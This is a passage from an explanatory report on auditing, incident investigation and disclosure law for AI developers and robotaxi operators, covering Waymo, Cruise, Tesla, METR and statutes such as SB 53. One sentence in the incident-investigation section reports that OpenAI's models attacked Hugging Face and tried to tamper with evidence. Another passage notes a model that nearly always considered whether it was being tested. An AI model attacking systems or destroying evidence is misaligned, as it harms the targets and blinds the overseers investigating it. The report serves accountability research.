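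The Gujarat results suggest that even a score of 2 for the principal is generous. Under the old system, the factories paid outside firms to audit them, which is the arrangement a 2 describes, and those auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations. The reforms moved the auditors close to a 3.

### Whether the auditor can publish

AI developers mostly negotiate separate, confidential contracts with their evaluators. These contracts can give the developer a say over the evaluation's scope, its timing and what the evaluator may publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues, so readers can't ask those testers whether they agree with the company's summary. An evaluator who publishes bad news may also lose early access to the next model, even if nobody threatens this.

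Some standard terms for third-party evaluations now exist. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of evaluation organisations formed in December 2025. Under its first standard, payment may not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. A contract to audit a failure report should also guarantee that the auditor can publish the verdict and list any evidence the operator refused to provide.

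Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. Companies would then benefit less from leaving an auditor unable to reach a verdict. If the fleet's operator won't hand over the log for the night of the scrape, the auditor could count the crash against it. The rule is harder to apply when the operator says it lost the log by accident.

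A company can also avoid an audit. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports straight to the regulator, but in a typical year about 30% of the factories filed no report. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that the dirtiest factories under the old system were more likely not to file. Voluntary audits of AI developers and robotaxi companies probably have the same problem.

### Audits and investigations so far

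#### Waymo and TÜV SÜD

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has reviewed three of Waymo's safety programmes. Waymo commissioned the reviews and presumably paid for them.

The first review covered Waymo's work with police and fire crews. Waymo (2024) called it the industry's first outside validation of such a programme. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests that checked, among other things, whether the cars recognised an officer's instructions and could handle an active accident scene. These tests gave direct evidence of what the cars could do, but everyone on the course knew a test was under way.

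In November 2025, Waymo announced audits of its remote assistance and of its safety case programme. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The audits took several months, according to the announcement quoted in CleanTechnica (2025). EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD found the safety case framework in line with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with the international standard ISO 15026-2.

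Waymo (2025) describes the purpose of the audit as verifying its "methods and processes", but a company can have a sound procedure for counting crashes and still miscount them. Khlaaf argues in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* that an audit should test a specific claim for which the company can be held accountable. For a failure report, that claim would be the crash count or the mileage.

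Two months after the announcement of TÜV SÜD's audit, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. TÜV SÜD's findings could still be correct, since good procedures don't prevent every human error, but the audit is not evidence that such errors are rare.

The crash study by IIHS, the insurers' research body, is more independent than TÜV SÜD's audits because Waymo doesn't pay for it, but the researchers had less access. They couldn't see Waymo's internal records and relied on the mileage that Waymo publishes.

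#### The US safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has both independence and access. Taxpayers fund it, and it can compel companies to produce evidence. It also makes the companies involved in a crash "parties" to its inquiry. Parties supply engineers and records and may propose findings, but the board alone determines the cause.

The arrangement lets a company that may be at fault take part in the investigation. The advantage is the company's expertise, which the board needed from Ford to read the data modules in the two crashed Fords. The board doesn't have to accept a party's account, and it checked Ford's explanation for one module's missing data against police video.

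Parties must not publish information about the crash before the board does. In 2018, the board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal Autopilot crash in California for publishing such information, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. A company that loses party status must still hand over evidence.

An NTSB inquiry examines one crash, or a few similar ones, in depth. It can show that a reporting system misses crashes, as the Ford inquiry did, but it doesn't verify a company's crash rate.

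#### Reviews of AI developers

In 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's method, test results, and descriptions of its safeguards and how people use the models. In a related review, METR read an unredacted document and could therefore say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of check takes little effort and is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

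Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. At that level, an auditor cannot rule out that the company omitted something. METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relied on Anthropic for access to the evidence.

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. They saw earlier, unpublished drafts of the assessment and recommended changes, which was closer to peer review than to an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A rival has the expertise and no reason to flatter, but it may hold back if it expects the other company to review its models next.

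Government institutes don't depend on developers for money. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and published its finding that the model nearly always considered whether it was being tested. The institute still needs developers' cooperation for early access, and it can't easily tell how differently the model would behave in ordinary use.

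Incident investigators may also find that the AI has tried to tamper with the evidence, as they did after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. If the tampering succeeds and nobody outside the company has a copy, access to the company's files is of limited use.

### Cost, secrecy and security

The first objection is that audits cost too much. A $1 million audit is a small expense for a leading AI developer but could ruin the shop. While audits are voluntary, careless companies can also avoid the cost that careful ones bear. These are reasons to make audits compulsory and to match their level to the risk. The shop could have a few thousand refunds checked for far less than $1 million. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

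Companies also object that auditors will learn their secrets, and an auditor who works for several rivals could pass on ideas without meaning to. Businesses negotiating a merger face the same problem and handle it with "clean teams", which see the confidential files but take no part in commercial decisions. An AI developer can similarly let auditors work on its premises and have them publish only a summary. But a confidentiality agreement should cover trade secrets and not the auditors' verdict, because otherwise the developer could use it to hide a bad result.

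The strongest objection to giving auditors access is the security risk. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and each additional person with access gives thieves another opportunity. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can reduce the need for direct access. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such arrangement on Nvidia hardware, but as of January 2026 they had used it only with small systems that had no customers.

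This objection applies mainly to audits of what a model could do if misused. To check the shop's failure rate, an auditor needs the list of refund requests and the payment ledger, neither of which contains the model's weights.

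## What the law makes operators disclose, and the penalties for false reports

An auditor working under contract sees only what the operator agrees to show, but a regulator can demand evidence and punish a company that lies. An operator can still keep a failure from the public in three ways:

- It can fail to report an event that the law requires it to report.
- It can file a report that is false or leaves out something important.
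- It can report truthfully to the regulator and keep the content confidential.

If a robotaxi scrapes a van and the crash is reportable, the fleet's operator breaks US law by filing no report or by knowingly writing that the van hit the robotaxi. The operator usually breaks no law if it describes the crash accurately and marks the description confidential, but then nobody outside the regulator can check the description.

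### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph with her under it.

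Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with a California regulator. The firm found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials on 3 October.

Cruise's staff nevertheless left the dragging out of what they told three regulators:

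- **NHTSA.** Staff described the crash in a video call without mentioning the dragging, and the part of the video that showed it did not play. That afternoon, Cruise filed the written report that the Standing General Order then required within a day. The form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the narrative ended before the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day.
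- **The California DMV.** Officials say that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remember playing all of it. Quinn Emanuel thought they probably had, but that a poor connection may have hidden the end.
- **The California Public Utilities Commission**, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. A Cruise employee told an analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact.

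The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. NHTSA noticed the omission when it watched the video. The utilities commission received its copy on 19 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the first written report that described the dragging came on 3 November, a month after the crash.

#### How the false reports came about

A paralegal drafted the first report and told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging. But a lawyer who had to approve the draft had discussed the dragging with a colleague earlier that day. Before the follow-up report, due ten days after the crash, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal then reported that there were no updates,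 and nobody reviewed his decision.

Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. Two employees told the law firm that a colleague had expressed relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. The firm concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The law firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but Cruise and GM were its clients and it interviewed no regulators. Its report is useful for establishing the sequence of events but is much weaker evidence of intent.

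#### The penalties

| Date | Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Unsafe cars, and misrepresentation of safety information | Suspension of two permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | 15 days without a full account | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
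| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000, and a three-year deferred prosecution |

The suspension covered Cruise's commercial service and driverless testing, but not tests with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. It probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise cut its workforce soon afterwards, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

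The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rules by omitting essential facts, so the commission did not have to prove intent. The ruling also objected to a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

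Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000, and the commission asked why Cruise shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) describes the resulting $112,500 as the maximum allowed. It was the maximum under the provision the commission applied, but the commission's 2023 ruling had also listed another provision, which allowed fines of up to $100,000 per offence.

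NHTSA required Cruise to report every 90 days on its miles driven in each zip code, its software updates and its known traffic violations, including those that led to no citation. NHTSA doesn't require other companies to report this mileage, and it obtained Cruise's only after a false report.

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, so prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives several reasons for this leniency: Cruise had published its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents, and parted with the employees it held responsible.

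### The disputed data in Benavides v. Tesla

A company can also withhold data about a crash from the people injured in it. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran a stop sign in Florida at about 62 mph while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla had no duty to report the crash under the Standing General Order, which was issued two years later.

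Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had saved at the time of the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer, along with evidence that the car had uploaded a copy to Tesla minutes after the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. Tesla said it had made honest mistakes in handling it.

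In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a Model S killed a pedestrian. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of that compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million. The appeal still appears to be pending.

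The jury decided whether Tesla was liable for the crash, not whether it had hidden data, so the $243 million is not a penalty for concealment. But the plaintiffs had a strong reason to look for the data, the lawsuit gave them a legal right to demand them, and the car held a second copy. Without a lawsuit, a crash would rarely get such a search.

### What companies may hide from the public

The three fields of a crash report that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential all matter to anyone judging a system's safety:

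- **The version of the automation.** Without it, readers can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update.
- **Whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed the system for.** Without it, they can't tell a failure in those conditions from use somewhere the system was never meant to work.
- **The narrative.** Without it, they usually can't tell what the car did wrong.

Tesla redacts all three on virtually every report about its driver-assistance systems, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). The reports cover nearly 4,000 crashes, and Tesla has withheld the narrative for 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

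Even after redaction, the public can see the city, the month, the car's model, its speed before the crash and the time of day. Lambert matches these details with local news and police accounts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches, both from October 2025. In each crash, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a Tesla with driver assistance on stopped in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it and its driver died. The public files give each car's speed as zero but not the reason it stopped. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches.

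This method works best for deaths, because newspapers cover them. It would rarely identify a minor crash, and it can't supply the software version.

European regulators also keep some safety information confidential. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and withheld its safety review from the public at Tesla's request.

#### Trade secrets and safety

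The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the redacted fields, and Tesla opposed their release in 2025, arguing that competitors could use them to judge each version of its hardware and software and count the crashes involving it. A company that spends heavily on learning which designs work has a real interest in keeping the results secret. US law also makes such information fairly easy to protect. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company asking the government to withhold information generally doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

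Outsiders need a count of crashes by software version to find out whether an update made the cars more dangerous. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that an account of a crash on a public road should almost never be confidential.

Making the narrative public seems right. It mostly describes events that anyone on the road could have seen, and other large carmakers publish theirs, although they file far fewer reports and so have less to lose. Publication also lets witnesses and firefighters notice when a narrative is wrong. Cruise falsified its report by leaving out of the narrative that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If the narrative is confidential, only the regulator can catch such an omission, and it has to look at other evidence to do so.

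Tesla has a better argument for withholding the version number. NHTSA could compromise by replacing each version number with a random code. Readers could then see that one version had many crashes without learning which one, although anybody who knew the release dates could probably guess.

### What other laws require

The Standing General Order applies to vehicles in the United States. Other laws cover AI systems or vehicles elsewhere, and several are not yet fully in force.

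| Law | In force | What a company must report | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority |
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
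| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Automated Vehicles Act (UK) | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 | Safety information that the regulator requires | Fines; up to 2 years in prison, or 14 in the gravest cases |
| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | 2021 and 2024 | Safety-critical events, to the authority that approved the car | Loss of approval |

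#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. Zhao and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. The duty to report serious incidents also applies to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

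A provider has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if somebody died, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. But it doesn't have to report until it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. This gives the provider more discretion than the Standing General Order's 30-second window, which applies whatever the cause.

The AI Act would help little in either of the running examples, because cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules and a shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system.

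#### California and New York

The RAISE Act, like SB 53, covers the developers of the most powerful AI models. Both laws penalise false statements as well as missing reports, which is important because outsiders may have no safety information beyond what a developer publishes. SB 53 exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The public learns little from incident reports under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Neither these two laws nor the AI Act requires a developer to publish how often its system fails at ordinary tasks.

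#### The UK and the UN

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is the most direct attempt to punish false reporting. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or withholds such information when it has a duty to provide it. Managers can go to prison, and the maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the false or missing information concerned a danger that then led to a death or serious injury.

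A company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions. That would be hard to prove for a company that, like Cruise, let a paralegal decide alone whether the report of a serious crash needed an update.

The UN rules work through vehicle approval. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's system under Regulation 171, so Tesla has to report safety-critical events to that authority. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which also includes reporting of events in service.

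### Protection for whistleblowers

Secrets are harder to keep when many employees know them. If more than 100 people at Cruise knew on 3 October about the dragging, any of them could have told a regulator that the written report was incomplete.

Under US law, carmakers and their suppliers may not retaliate against employees who report safety violations. Under a 2015 law, an employee or contractor whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive 10% to 30% of them. The law covers breaches of reporting duties as well as defects, if they are likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. In 2021, NHTSA made its first award under the law, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer.

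A Cruise employee who had exposed the false report might have received between $150,000 and $450,000 from NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty, which is not much for somebody who may never work in the industry again. If the penalty had been $900,000, the employee would have received no award.

SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules don't cover an engineer who knows that a company has understated how often its agent gets refunds wrong, though California's general whistleblower law may protect the engineer if the false figure is itself illegal. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

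No whistleblower can reveal a scrape that nobody at the company heard of.

### When a penalty deters

A company that weighs only money will hide a failure if it expects to gain more than it loses. If p is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from hiding, the penalty deters only if:

p × F > G

In its September 2025 letter to Tesla about late crash reports, NHTSA gives the maximum penalty for a related series of daily violations as $139,356,994. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most about $28 million. Suppose a robotaxi company fears that a bad crash would cost it a $40 million contract. The maximum penalty would deter it from hiding the crash only if the chance of detection were at least 29%.

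Even this overstates the threat, because few cases could reach the maximum penalty. NHTSA can demand up to $27,874 a day for one violation, so a single missing report would take nearly 14 years to reach the maximum. After one year, the penalty could be at most $10.2 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty would then be at most about $2 million.

Actual penalties are also well below the maximum. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was about 1% of it. NHTSA doesn't explain how it chose the amount. If it treated the two incomplete reports as separate violations lasting 31 and 23 days, the penalty for 54 days at $27,874 a day would be about $1.5 million. But the daily rate was slightly lower in 2024, so the match may be a coincidence.

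A company often loses much more than the fine. The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla is larger than NHTSA's maximum penalty. If losing its permits would cost a robotaxi company $500 million, a 20% chance of losing them is an expected cost of $100 million, which may deter concealment better than any fine NHTSA could impose.

A regulator can also increase the chance of detection. Doubling it from 20% to 40% has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty, and doesn't require a new law if the regulator can already obtain police reports and insurance claims. Better detection also works on companies that are too poor to pay a large fine. For a scrape that has only a 0.1% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be 1,000 times the gain, which no court is likely to allow.

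Hiding many failures is riskier than hiding one. If each hidden crash independently has a 5% chance of being discovered, a company that hides 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will be. One discovery can lead a regulator to examine all the others. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also covered four older reports, to which the company had added missing details.

The formula assumes that a company weighs the odds before deciding what to report. Cruise's conduct fits that assumption badly. Police, firefighters and bystanders had been at the scene and NHTSA had the video, so the dragging was almost certain to come out, and a company that weighed the odds would have reported it. Penalties can still help in such cases, though less directly, by giving managers a reason to put a trained person in charge of reports.

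### The objection that penalties discourage reporting

Heavy penalties can make people less willing to admit mistakes. Suppose an operator discovers that it should have reported a crash 100 days ago. If it reports the crash now, it admits to 100 daily violations, for which NHTSA could demand up to $2.8 million. If it stays silent until the end of the year, and the chance of detection by then is 20%, its expected penalty is at most $2 million, so silence would be cheaper.

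A regulator can reverse this by charging much less for violations that a company reports itself. If the operator in the example paid only a tenth of the maximum, or $280,000, it would do better to confess. The discount should apply only if the company reports the violation before the regulator finds out. Federal prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating after they had told it about their investigation. Such credit may help investigators, but it gives other companies little reason to come forward early.

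The objection is stronger if the law punishes the failure itself as well as its concealment. An operator that expects to lose its permit for honestly reporting a scrape will be tempted not to report it. A regulator can't promise to ignore dangerous driving, but it can make the penalty for hiding a crash clearly worse than the consequences of reporting it.

Penalties can also discourage companies from finding out about crashes. A carmaker has to report only the crashes it has notice of, so it can lower its risk of penalties for late reports by collecting less data. Higher fines would strengthen that incentive unless the law also required carmakers to detect crashes.

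#### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation separates the reporting of mistakes from their punishment. Since 1976, US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, not the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

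The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's licence for unintentionally breaking a rule if the pilot files a confidential report within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines and other operators have to notify the NTSB of accidents even if they have filed a confidential report.

The same division would suit robotaxis. Test drivers, remote assistants and engineers could confidentially report near misses and software faults to a body that can't punish them. Crash reporting would stay compulsory, with penalties for false reports. For example, if the employer never learned who had written the report, a remote assistant who wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals could explain what the screen had shown without risking their job.

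The aviation scheme protects individuals, who often have more to fear from an honest report than their employer does. A robotaxi company has a stronger motive to use such protection to escape consequences, so the protection should cover employees but not the company's own crash reports.

Confidential reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people choose whether to file them. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often an event happens. If near-miss reports doubled after a robotaxi company joined such a scheme, its cars might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have become more willing to file reports.
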